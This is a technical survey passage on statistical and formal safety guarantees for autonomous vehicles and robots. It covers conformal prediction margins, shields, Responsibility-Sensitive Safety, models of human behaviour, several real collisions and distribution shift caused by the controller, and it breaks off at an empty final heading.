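A vehicle needs a correct set at every step. If each of 20 sets contains the truth with probability 0.95 and their failures are independent, all 20 contain the truth with probability 0.36. If instead no two sets ever fail on the same run, every run includes a failure.

The simplest remedy is to divide α among the steps. The probability that at least one set fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so each of the 20 steps may fail with probability 0.05/20, or 0.0025. At that level, each step needs at least 399 calibration trajectories, and with exactly 399, its set is as wide as the largest error recorded at that step.

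The alternative is to give the whole trajectory a single score, such as its largest error at any step. The 95th smallest of 99 such scores then covers all 20 steps together, and 19 trajectories are enough for a finite set. However, predictions usually get worse further ahead, so the last step determines most of the scores, and the set at the first step is as wide as the set at the last. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, therefore divide each error by a typical size σₜ for its step before taking the maximum. If the resulting quantile is C, the set at step t has radius Cσₜ. With C = 1.5 and σₜ rising from 0.1 m to 1 m, the radius grows from 0.15 m to 1.5 m. Any fixed choice of σₜ gives valid sets, but a good choice makes them much smaller. Cleaveland and co-authors (2024) choose σₜ by numerical optimization, using trajectories not reused for calibration.

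Both approaches allow errors within a trajectory to depend on one another in any way, unlike a Markov chain built from a confusion matrix alone. If dark clothing hides a person in every image, that trajectory gets one very large score. The drawback is that a trajectory with a thousand images provides only one score.

### Margins for a planner and for a formula

An example in the survey shows how a controller can use a prediction set as a margin. A robot has to come within 0.6 units of two locations, one at step 5 and the other at step 15, but it only has noisy measurements of where they are. The score is the larger of the two measurement errors, and C is its 95% quantile. The planner has to bring the robot within 0.6 − C of each measured location, so the robot comes within 0.6 of the true locations whenever both errors are at most C. In tests with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration examples,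 each repeated 500 times, the measurement errors stayed within C in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases, as close to 95% as one would expect from 500 trials.

Lindemann and co-authors used the same idea in 2023 for moving obstacles. Their method is a form of model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and replans. If the vehicle has to stay 2 m from a person, and the prediction set for some step has a radius of 0.7 m, the plan has to stay 2.7 m from the predicted position at that step. The vehicle then keeps its distance for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α, provided the 1 − α coverage holds jointly for all people and all predictions, and the planner finds a feasible plan each time. Very wide sets may leave the planner with no feasible plan.

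Rahaman and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails if people behave differently from those in the calibration data. They therefore enlarge the sets to cover every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration distribution. They also generate new calibration data for the current conditions, using a learned model whose input is an observable quantity such as traffic density. In their simulations with changed conditions, the 2023 method led to more safety violations than theirs. The enlarged sets are valid only if the true shift is no larger than the chosen distance, and the engineer must justify that choice.

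A monitor can also apply conformal prediction to the robustness margin of a signal temporal logic formula. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) proposes two ways to do this, both starting with a network that predicts the rest of a trajectory from its beginning.

In the direct method, the score is the predicted margin minus the true one, so a large score means an over-optimistic prediction. If C is the quantile of these scores, the true margin is at least the predicted margin minus C with probability 1 − α. The monitor reports that the formula will be satisfied when the predicted margin exceeds C. In the indirect method, the monitor builds a set for the state at each future step, with α divided among the steps, and computes the worst margin that these sets allow. This method is more conservative and needs more data, but it helps identify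 which part of the formula might be violated.

The first test used a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. Dividing α = 0.05 by 200 gives 0.00025 per step, so the indirect method needed at least 3,999 calibration flights, and the researchers had 5,680. With the direct method, the predicted margin exceeded the actual margin by more than C in 4 of 100 test flights. Neither method classified a flight as safe that later violated the limit.

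The second test used a car in CARLA that had to stay near the centre of its lane through a long bend. With only 200 calibration runs for each of two steering controllers, the researchers used just the direct method. The bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. The monitor gave one false all-clear for the controller that had learned by imitation and none for the other.

The theorem in this paper states that if the predicted margin exceeds C, which is when the monitor gives the all-clear, the run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − α. But this probability is an average over all runs, including those without an all-clear. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the fraction of all-clears that are false, which is the error rate an operator relying on them needs. With α = 0.05, the monitor gives a false all-clear in at most 50 of every 1,000 runs on average. If it clears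 900 of the 1,000 runs, at most about 6% of the all-clears are false, but if it clears only 100, half could be.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often vary more with the vehicle's state than with time. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, no matter when the vehicle reaches that speed. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and computes a separate error bound for each.

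The score for a trajectory in a region is its largest error there, and the bound for each of the M regions may fail with probability α/M. With seven regions and α = 0.05, this requires at least 139 trajectories, whereas dividing α among 90 time steps would require 1,799. A verification tool then computes the sets of states that the system can reach if every error stays within the bound for its region. With probability at least 1 − α, the real trajectory stays inside the computed sets.

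The researchers tested the method on the underpowered hill-climbing car that Peper and colleagues also used. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the true speed. The computed sets cover the first 90 steps from rest near the bottom of the valley, including the part where the car builds up momentum. The network had trained on sharp images and the test images were blurred, but the guarantee remained valid because the calibration images had the same blur.

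The method used 500 of the 2,000 calibration trajectories to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to compute the bounds. A search algorithm chose regions that keep the bounds small where the car spends most of its time, with extra weight on early steps because early errors have more time to grow. With these regions, the widest set of possible positions at any step measured 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. The corresponding width was 0.939 with one bound for the whole track, 0.203 with seven regions of equal width, and 0.225 with the time-based method of Cleaveland and co-authors.

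A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), compares the method with a stronger version of the baseline. When the time-based method used 200 trajectories instead of 100 to choose its scales, its widest set shrank to 0.177, so using seven regions still had an advantage, but a smaller one than first appeared. Verification also took 256 hours instead of 48, because the tool has to follow each case separately whenever the possible positions straddle a boundary between regions.

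With seven regions, the error bounds held throughout 95.2% of the 2,000 test trajectories, compared with 94.2% for the time-based method. Some region-based variants also fell slightly below 95%. These shortfalls are consistent with the theorem because coverage varies from one calibration set to another.

The gain was much smaller for a simulated racing car, one tenth of full size, that estimates its position from lidar. Verification with the best regions certified a distance of about 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm for the time-based method, and the total area of the reachable sets fell by half a per cent. Most of the branching came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to save time, which makes the sets larger. With at most 25 branches per step, verification took 49 hours and certified a distance of only 9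 cm. Raising the limit to 100 increased the time to 109 hours and the distance to 21 cm, but raising it further did not improve the distance.

In both papers, the calibration trajectories come from the controller being verified. A different controller would take the car through other states, or through the same states at different speeds, so the engineer would have to calibrate again.

### A shield that acts on sets

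When perception returns a set of possible states, the controller has to act without knowing which one is the true state. For continuous systems, Yang, Pappas, Mangharam and Lindemann (2023) combine conformal bounds on the state estimate with a barrier function. This is a function of the state whose value the controller keeps above zero to stay in the safe region. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies systems with a finite number of states and uses a shield, which removes unsafe actions and lets the controller choose among the rest.

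The method starts with a shield for an agent that always knows its state. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield removes every action whose risk exceeds a limit λ. When perception is imperfect, a classifier returns a set of states, and the agent may take an action only if the original shield allows it in every state in the set.

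This rule can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose an aircraft is at the far left of a taxiway, and the image doesn't show clearly whether it is pointing left or right. If it is pointing left, only a right turn keeps it on the taxiway. If it is pointing right, turning further right takes it past the permitted angle. No action is therefore safe in both states.

The researchers tested the shield on a version of the taxiing task with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. They placed the robot at random on a taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images, using 825 for calibration and 825 for testing. As in the original study, five bands of distance and three of heading gave 15 states. The shield looked five steps ahead, and the researchers varied the coverage (95%, 99% or 99.5%) and the risk limit (λ = 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1). For runs of up to 30 steps, they used PRISM to compute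 the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing. The baseline used a single estimate and the ordinary shield, which always left the robot at least one action.

Conformal sets generally reduced the probability of failure. At 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and could finish more often than the baseline. Higher coverage made the sets larger, so fewer actions were safe in every state of a set. At 99% and 99.5%, the robot was very likely to get stuck and finished less often than the baseline. Failures fell at these levels partly because some runs got stuck before they could fail. A lower risk limit had a similar effect because it removed more actions.

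In the study, a run ends when the robot is stuck. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a real system could halt or call an operator instead. But halting is not always safe, for example when the delivery vehicle is on its crossing. Coverage also doesn't ensure that any safe action exists.

These results come from a model that draws the set at each step independently, so like the earlier taxiing models it leaves out errors that persist from one step to the next. The 825 test images also provide only about 55 per state. By the rule of three, a set that never appeared for some state could still have a probability of about 5% there.

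In the published model, the robot carries out the chosen action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. If it is at the far left and pointing left, a command to turn right therefore fails immediately with probability 0.1, and later steps add to the risk. At λ = 0.1, a shield that looks five moves ahead should allow no action in this state, yet the paper reports at least one allowed action in every state. This may be because the model checker counted internal steps rather than moves, and five internal steps make up one move.

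For an agent with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove a global bound. If the agent starts in a state with an allowed action and never gets stuck, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵀ.

For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound on the probability of failure is 0.958. Lowering it to 0.05 would require a λ of about 0.0017, and some states in the published taxiing model have no action with a risk that low. Looking further ahead doesn't improve the bound. Scarbro and colleagues show that it is the best possible in general, because an agent may have an action that fails with probability λ every time it is taken. They also construct a system in which a shielded agent is almost certain to get stuck, so it is a substantial assumption that an agent never gets stuck.

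There is no global theorem for imperfect perception. The researchers aim instead for a local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an action the shield allows has a risk of at most λ in the true state. This guarantee would cover only one step at a time, and it assumes that perception is perfect at all later steps. If each image's prediction set has a 95% chance of containing the true state and errors are independent, the probability that all 30 sets in a run contain the true state is only 0.21.

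Scarbro and colleagues state in their abstract that the shield results in local safety, but they do not prove the local guarantee in the main text. Proving it is difficult because the calibration data come from an unshielded agent, while the guarantee concerns a shielded one. The two agents take different actions and so spend different shares of their time in each state. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centre line and 79% of the time near the edges. If a fifth of the calibration images come from the edges, average coverage is 95%. If the shielded agent spends half its time near the edges, its coverage is 89%. Scarbro and colleagues propose to collect new data with the shielded agent, recalibrate and repeat, but each recalibration changes the shield and so the states the agent visits.

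## Models of human behaviour and what each can guarantee

Even a vehicle that perceives everyone around it perfectly needs a model of human behaviour, because its safety depends on where those people will be in a few seconds. If the model rules out very few behaviours, the guarantee holds for almost anything people do, but the vehicle has little room to move. Each further assumption about people's behaviour gives the vehicle more room, but the guarantee can fail if that assumption is wrong.

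### Anything physically possible

The most cautious models limit only how fast a person can move. A pedestrian who never exceeds 2 m/s will be within 6 m of their present position after three seconds. This disc is the pedestrian's reachable set, the set of all positions that the model allows at that time. A program computes such sets step by step. It starts with a set R₀ of all positions the person may have now, and then applies

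Rₖ₊₁ = {x + uΔt : x in Rₖ, u in U},

where U is the set of permitted velocities and Δt is the length of a step. Perception error enters through R₀. If the vehicle knows the person's position to within 0.3 m, the radius after three seconds is 6.3 m.

A controller can use these sets by letting the vehicle move only when it could still stop before reaching any of them. This guarantee holds on every run and needs no data about behaviour. However, it ensures only that the vehicle will be stationary when any contact occurs, since a person can always walk into a parked vehicle.

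This guarantee requires a lot of space. The delivery vehicle takes 2.5 seconds and 3 m to stop from 2 m/s. Somebody walking towards it covers 5 m in that time, so it has to keep 8 m away from anyone ahead. If it travelled at 0.5 m/s, it could come within about 2.4 m. These distances are safe only if nobody runs. With a limit of 15 m/s, which nobody exceeds, the vehicle travelling at 2 m/s would need a clear distance of about 40 m.

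In a crowd, no such distance exists. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so busy that the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. At 0.8 people per square metre, the highest density in the study, the nearest person in a randomly scattered crowd is on average 0.56 m away and could reach the robot in under 0.3 seconds.

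The study's remedy is a statistical model in which people and robot make way for each other. In 488 runs, a robot using this model, with several possible goals for each person, did about as well as a human remote operator at crowd densities near 0.8. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. But the cooperative model gives only probabilities, and its main assumption fails when a person doesn't make way.

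Another way to shrink the sets is to assume that people obey the law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does this for a car on a road with a no-passing sign. The method expresses the traffic rules in temporal logic and removes every behaviour that violates them. Removing only the forbidden areas would not be enough, because a car that overtakes illegally and returns to its lane is then in a permitted place. Since only legal behaviours remain, the guarantee no longer covers a driver who ignores the sign.

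### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts from the fact that no car in traffic can rule out every collision. A car surrounded by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The paper therefore proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of written limits on reasonable behaviour. A vehicle may assume that others keep within these limits, and it must respond in a prescribed way when a situation becomes dangerous.

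The best-known rule sets the minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The worst case is that the front car brakes at its assumed maximum rate B while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ, and then brakes at only b. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

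Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 65.4 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so the minimum gap is 40.4 m. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous periods that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The guarantee has no time limit and involves no probabilities, but it requires that the front car never reverse or brake harder than B.

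If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 5 m less, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. Raising B makes the assumption safer but requires a longer gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the gap would be the full 65.4 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. Regulators could debate a limit on braking far more easily than the list of forbidden car positions that Li and colleagues' algorithm produced for car-following.

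The formula also requires b to be smaller than B, which matters because the paper suggests a higher b for robotic cars. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 9 m/s², and the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Both need 50 m to stop, so with no response time the formula allows a gap of zero. But the rear car would gain 10 m on the front one before their speeds matched, so they would collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the rules for driving in one direction in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion.

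For pedestrians, RSS uses the same reasoning with other numbers. For a person standing in a residential street, it assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s², so they move at most 0.5 m from where they started. The physical limit allowed 6 m after three seconds. The RSS distance is so small because it assumes that the pedestrian will also notice the danger and stop. For somebody running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 m "using the same parameters", but its own formula gives only about 5 m. The published figure is the more cautious one, but an engineer who relied on the formula would leave only a third of that space.

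### A guarantee that is partly about blame

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they failed to give the prescribed response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everybody complies. When other people may not comply, the guarantee for a single complying vehicle is only that it will never cause an accident, as the rules define "cause".

One of the paper's examples is close to the delivery vehicle's situation. A pedestrian faces a red light at a zebra crossing, and an approaching vehicle has a green one. The vehicle may continue at normal speed, but if the pedestrian steps out while it can still stop, it must, because "right of way is given, not taken". If the pedestrian steps out too late for the vehicle to stop and is hit, the vehicle is not responsible. The delivery vehicle's assumption G(c → X ¬p) also puts such a collision outside the guarantee,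 but unlike RSS, it does not assign fault.

Designers make similar assumptions about people hidden from view. They may assume that no pedestrian will suddenly run out from behind a parked car, because a vehicle that allowed for the worst case at every parked car could hardly move. The assumption is reasonable for traffic as a whole, but the resulting guarantee does not cover the accident that drivers most need to avoid on a street with children.

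Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a collision can also occur with neither vehicle at fault. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it, which had kept a safe distance, hits that vehicle. RSS allowed the following car to assume that the car ahead was responding properly, and the car ahead broke the rules by swerving so late but wasn't in the collision.

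*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a set of obligations and permissions. Drivers must not be aggressive but may be assertive, and the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions, more than a way of driving. Both descriptions suggest that the theorem is uncontroversial and that most disagreement will be about the numbers it uses.

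The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the properties of other road users that a safety model must at least consider in a range of traffic scenarios, such as their maximum speed, acceleration, braking rate and response time. It does not set values for these properties, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard while one assumes that cars ahead brake at up to 8 m/s² and the other assumes 10 m/s². That difference changes the gap in the example from 40 m to 45 m.

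### Drivers and operators as Markov chains

A probabilistic model doesn't have to rule out any behaviour as unreasonable. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) model a driver as a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets, much like an interval MDP without the choice of actions. They recorded several people in a driving simulator, who answered calls or texts for some of the time. An algorithm sorted the recordings into 50 kinds of road situation and, within each, three kinds of body posture, giving 150 groups.

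The steering in each group predicts the next 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels 32 m. If a tenth of the predicted paths leave the road, the chain moves to an unsafe state with probability about 0.1. Linking such steps gives a model of a longer manoeuvre, such as a right turn followed by a left. An algorithm by Puggelli and co-authors (2013) then finds, in polynomial time, the highest probability of leaving the road that the sets allow. The model has separate states for attentive and distracted drivers, so it can represent a distraction that lasts, unlike a chain with a single average driver.

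As with an interval MDP, the bound is guaranteed only if the true probabilities lie within the sets, and the paper's method for sizing the sets gives little reason to think they do. For a measured probability p₀ and a "confidence level" CL, the interval runs from CL × p₀ to (2 − CL) × p₀. With CL = 0.95 and p₀ = 0.1, the interval is 0.095 to 0.105, however much data there is. If the 0.1 came from 10 paths out of 100, an exact 95% interval would be about 0.05 to 0.18. A higher CL also makes the interval narrower, whereas higher statistical confidence requires a wider one. The paper's alternative sets, based on likelihood, have the same property in the published formula.

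Behaviour that never occurred in the recordings gets a probability interval of 0 to 0, so the model treats it as impossible. Sadigh and colleagues collected just over an hour of training data. An hour contains 3,000 periods of 1.2 seconds, or 20 for each group, and an event that never occurred in 20 independent trials can still have a probability of 14%.

Psychology can fill some gaps in the data. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) converts a driver model in ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, into a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM. The conversion reduces seven variables to five to keep the number of states manageable. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses simple Markov chains to model how drivers in a user study changed their preferred level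 of automation during a journey.

Feng and co-authors (2016) use a human model for synthesis as well as checking. In their example, a drone surveys a road network with the help of a remote operator, whose performance depends on workload, skill and fatigue. They model the drone and operator together as an MDP when the probabilities of the operator's behaviour are known, and as a game with the operator as the second player when they aren't. The algorithm produces the best plan for an operator with given characteristics, so the guarantee applies to that operator and may not hold for another, or for the same person at the end of a long shift.

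### The noisily rational person

A Markov chain describes what people did in recorded situations. To predict behaviour in a new place, many researchers assume instead that people pursue goals, though imperfectly. In the noisily rational model, a person chooses action u with probability

P(u) ∝ exp(βQ(u)),

where Q(u) is the value of the action to the person and β ≥ 0 determines how reliably they choose the best one. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. Suppose there are two actions whose values differ by 2. The person takes the worse one with probability 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 3. If Q is minus the length of the remaining walk in metres, the worse action is a detour of 2 m.

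*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) interprets β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every movement. Suppose it assigns equal probability to β = 1 and β = 3, then sees the person take the 2 m detour. The probability of β = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.98. With Bayes' rule alone, it would take 32 direct moves to bring that probability back below 0.5, but the method also gives older observations less weight.

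The experiments used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replayed to a simulated quadcopter with a target collision probability below 1%. When the robot's model included the person's goal and all the obstacles, adjusting β made little difference compared with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. With either fixed setting, the robot came closer to the person and took longer to reach its goal. In a third test, people walked to two goals that were in the model and then to one that wasn't. All three methods kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

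A robot with very low confidence came closer to people, possibly because greater uncertainty spreads the predicted probability over a larger area and can bring the collision risk at each point below the limit. The quadcopter had to stay out of a square 0.3 m wide around the person, in a room 3.66 m wide. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of their being too close to any given point would be 0.67%. This is below the 1% limit, so, ignoring its own tracking error, the robot could plan to fly anywhere. A reachable set would have the opposite effect, because it grows as uncertainty increases.

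The paper describes the method as a probabilistic safety certificate, but its estimate of risk can be too low even when the human model is right. To save time, the robot uses the highest collision probability at any single moment in place of the probability for the whole path. If that probability is 1% at each of 20 moments, the probability for the whole path can be anything from 1% to 20%, but the robot uses 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the robot.

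A deeper objection is that no value of β makes the prediction right if Q omits the person's real goal. Suppose that the person can walk in eight directions and that Q gives the direction of the real goal a below-average value. The model then gives that direction a probability of at most 1/8, whatever β is, so ten steps in a row towards the real goal have a probability of at most 1/8¹⁰, about one in a billion. At β = 0 the model predicts that the person will wander near their starting point, while the real person walks steadily away. Lowering β therefore stops the robot from relying on a wrong prediction but doesn't give it the right one. Fisac and colleagues also describe estimating the goal together with β, which works for goals on the robot's list.

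### How rare an event can a model describe?

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, ask whether any of these probabilities are accurate enough for safety. A car that is safe with probability 0.999 over every ten seconds would, on average, have a violation about every three hours. They argue that the failure probability δ should be at most 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds, or one violation in about 30 years of continuous driving. In the literature they surveyed, no planner with a noisily rational or hidden Markov model used a δ below 0.01.

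The models were tested on drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, under deliberately easy conditions. The test situations closely resembled the training situations, the models were given each driver's target lane, and predictions had to hold for only two seconds. A normal distribution gave roughly the right number of surprises for δ of 0.01 or more, but was badly wrong for rarer events. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions were no better. The noisily rational model had the same fault, because it reduces to a normal distribution in this setting. For δ near 10⁻⁷, the region predicted for each car extended into the neighbouring lanes, so even these inaccurate bounds left other cars little room to drive.

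Methods that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution need enough data to include rare events. The amount needed grew in proportion to 1/δ, and Cheng and colleagues project that reaching δ = 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving. All vehicles in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. By the rule of three, confirming a single failure rate of 10⁻⁸ would take only about 90 million kilometres at motorway speed. The projection is probably so much larger because the model has to learn a separate bound for each kind of situation.

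The target of 10⁻⁸ may be stricter than necessary. A driver who leaves the predicted region doesn't always cause a collision, because the space may be empty or the other car may have time to react. But even if only one such departure in a thousand led to a collision, the models would still need to be accurate at 10⁻⁵, far beyond what the tests supported. Redundancy also helps less than it does for sensors. An engineer can add a second, independent sensor, but two predictors of the same pedestrian will tend to fail together. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose combining learned predictions with rules that people must obey, such as not pretending to yield and then accelerating. Like RSS, this approach assumes that people follow the rules, and some may not.

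### Neural trajectory predictors

Many recent systems predict movement with a neural network that takes the last few seconds of everyone's motion, usually with a map, and returns several possible paths with a score for each. This approach makes the fewest explicit assumptions about why people move as they do, but it depends most on future traffic resembling the training data.

The usual accuracy figures are of limited use for safety. Argoverse 2, a public benchmark of recorded city traffic, lets a network propose six paths for the next six seconds and scores the best of them. Zhou and co-authors reported in 2023 that, on average, the best of six paths from their network, QCNet, ended about 1.2 m from the true position, while the path the network rated most likely ended about 4 m away. A vehicle cannot know in advance which path is best, so it has to plan for all six and for cases where all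 six are wrong.

Improving a network's average accuracy doesn't bound its errors. Cheng and colleagues note that most networks represent uncertainty as a normal distribution or a mixture of them, so a network can predict the typical path well and still be wrong about rare ones. Generative networks, which produce random sample paths, avoid this assumption. However, they can fail to learn the true distribution, and with the models of 2021, generating enough samples to certify a very low risk would have taken at least a day. For any of these networks, conformal prediction can add a margin that is valid on average over encounters like those in the calibration data.

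Some hybrids use learned predictions to narrow a reachable set. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) divide recorded walks at a large junction in Tianjin into types of behaviour, such as crossing to the left, crossing illegally or not crossing. For a new pedestrian, the method computes a reachable set from the range of velocities in recorded walks of the same type that began nearby in a similar direction. In one scenario, the set covered an average of 652 m² when walks were not separated by type, 141 m² for crossing to the right and 64 m² for crossing straight ahead.

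Söderlund and colleagues prove that the set contains every position the pedestrian can reach if the type is right, the recordings are correctly labelled, and the recorded velocities include the extremes. In tests, the true position was inside the narrowed set about 91% of the time for predictions more than three seconds ahead. The theorem has no exceptions, so at least one of its conditions must have failed in the other 9%. The larger sets without types still missed about 2%, so wrong types were not the only problem. The researchers removed all movement slower than 0.5 m/s, which may leave out a pedestrian who suddenly stops in the road. They left to future work the classifier that would recognise types in traffic, and its mistakes would probably add to the 9%.

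A safer hybrid follows the Simplex pattern, in which the learned prediction guides the main controller and an emergency stop serves as the backup. If the stop always avoids the full physical reachable set, the guarantee depends only on the physical limits. But this hybrid still freezes in a dense crowd, because there isn't enough room for the emergency stop.

### Three collisions

None of the vehicles in the following accidents is known to have had a temporal-logic proof, so the accidents are evidence about the assumptions behind such proofs, not about the proofs themselves.

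In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would continue across the road. Its design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The board's stated probable cause was that the car's operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road.

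A model based on physical limits would not have required the car to classify her. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and detected her from roughly 110 m away, and firm braking would have stopped it in about 30 m. RSS would also have required it to brake, whether or not she had priority, because she had entered the road at a safe distance. The operator was the backup, so the safety of the test depended on an assumption about human attention, which also proved false.

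In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the two trucks persistently faced different directions, and it recalled the software in February 2024. Vehicles normally move in the direction they point, but a model that relies on this excludes a motion that is physically easy. The second collision also shows that errors across a fleet are not independent, since every car with the same software will make the same mistake in front of the same truck.

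The robotaxi company Zoox reported a simpler prediction failure in 2025. In April, one of its empty vehicles in Las Vegas collided with a car that had approached slowly from a driveway and stopped at the edge of the road. The software had predicted that the car would pull out. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to correct the software. A reachable set would have included both stopping and pulling out, but a vehicle that made room for both at every driveway would travel slowly through a city.

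## When people respond to the controller

A learned model of people describes how they behaved around an earlier vehicle, or with no vehicle present, and a new controller can change that behaviour. If the delivery vehicle starts to wait further back from the crossing, people who used to stop at the kerb may walk straight out. The data used to justify the new setting then no longer describe how people behave. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift, because the controller causes it.

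Other shifts happen whatever the controller does, for example when it rains or a school opens nearby. An engineer can respond to these by collecting new data and recalibrating, and need not do so again until conditions change. When the controller causes the shift, however, recalibrating changes the controller, which changes people's behaviour, so the new data may be out of date as soon as the engineer uses them.

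### The step that fails

Suppose an engineer computes a conformal margin from encounters recorded while the vehicle follows one policy (a rule for choosing actions). Installing the margin changes the policy. The conformal proof requires the next encounter to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, but the people in those encounters were reacting to the old policy, and the next person will react to the new one. The rest of the proof is still correct, since a plan that avoids the whole prediction set is safe whenever the set contains what the person actually does. But the proof no longer gives a lower bound on the probability that it does, and more data from the old policy would not restore one.

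*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no people in it. A quantity x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, the control input, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u. In the calibration runs, u is constant and negative, so x rises and every run is safe. If u is −0.1 for one second and x starts at a random point between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a 90% bound of 0.31 on the model's error. A controller that uses this margin must set u to at least 0.31 when x reaches zero, to push x up. This actually pushes x below zero, and a larger margin would push it down faster.

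### A loop between margin and behaviour

Let q be the margin the vehicle uses, in metres, and q′ the margin that people's behaviour then requires. Suppose a wider margin makes the vehicle more hesitant and pedestrians bolder, so that

q′ = 0.5 + 0.5q.

An engineer who starts with no margin finds that 0.5 m is needed and installs that margin, then finds that 0.75 m is needed, then 0.875 m, and so on towards 1 m. A margin of 1 m is a fixed point because it produces behaviour that requires exactly 1 m. Every earlier margin in the sequence is too small for the behaviour it produces. If the engineer starts from 2 m, the next margins are 1.5 m, 1.25 m and so on, and every margin is large enough.

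If people respond more strongly, so that q′ = 0.5 + 1.2q, the sequence from zero is 0.5, 1.1, 1.82, 2.68 m and so on, growing without limit. No margin is sufficient, because the required margin always exceeds the one in use.

The two cases behave differently because their slopes differ. Margins 1 m apart lead to requirements 0.5 m apart in the first case and 1.2 m apart in the second. A map that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor is called a contraction. By a theorem of Banach, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any start. A map that is not a contraction may have no fixed point, or may have one that the iteration moves away from. For example, q′ = 2.2 − 1.2q has a fixed point at 1 m, but an engineer who starts at 1.1 m gets 0.88, 1.14 and 0.83 m, each farther from 1 m than the last.

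### Iterating to a fixed point

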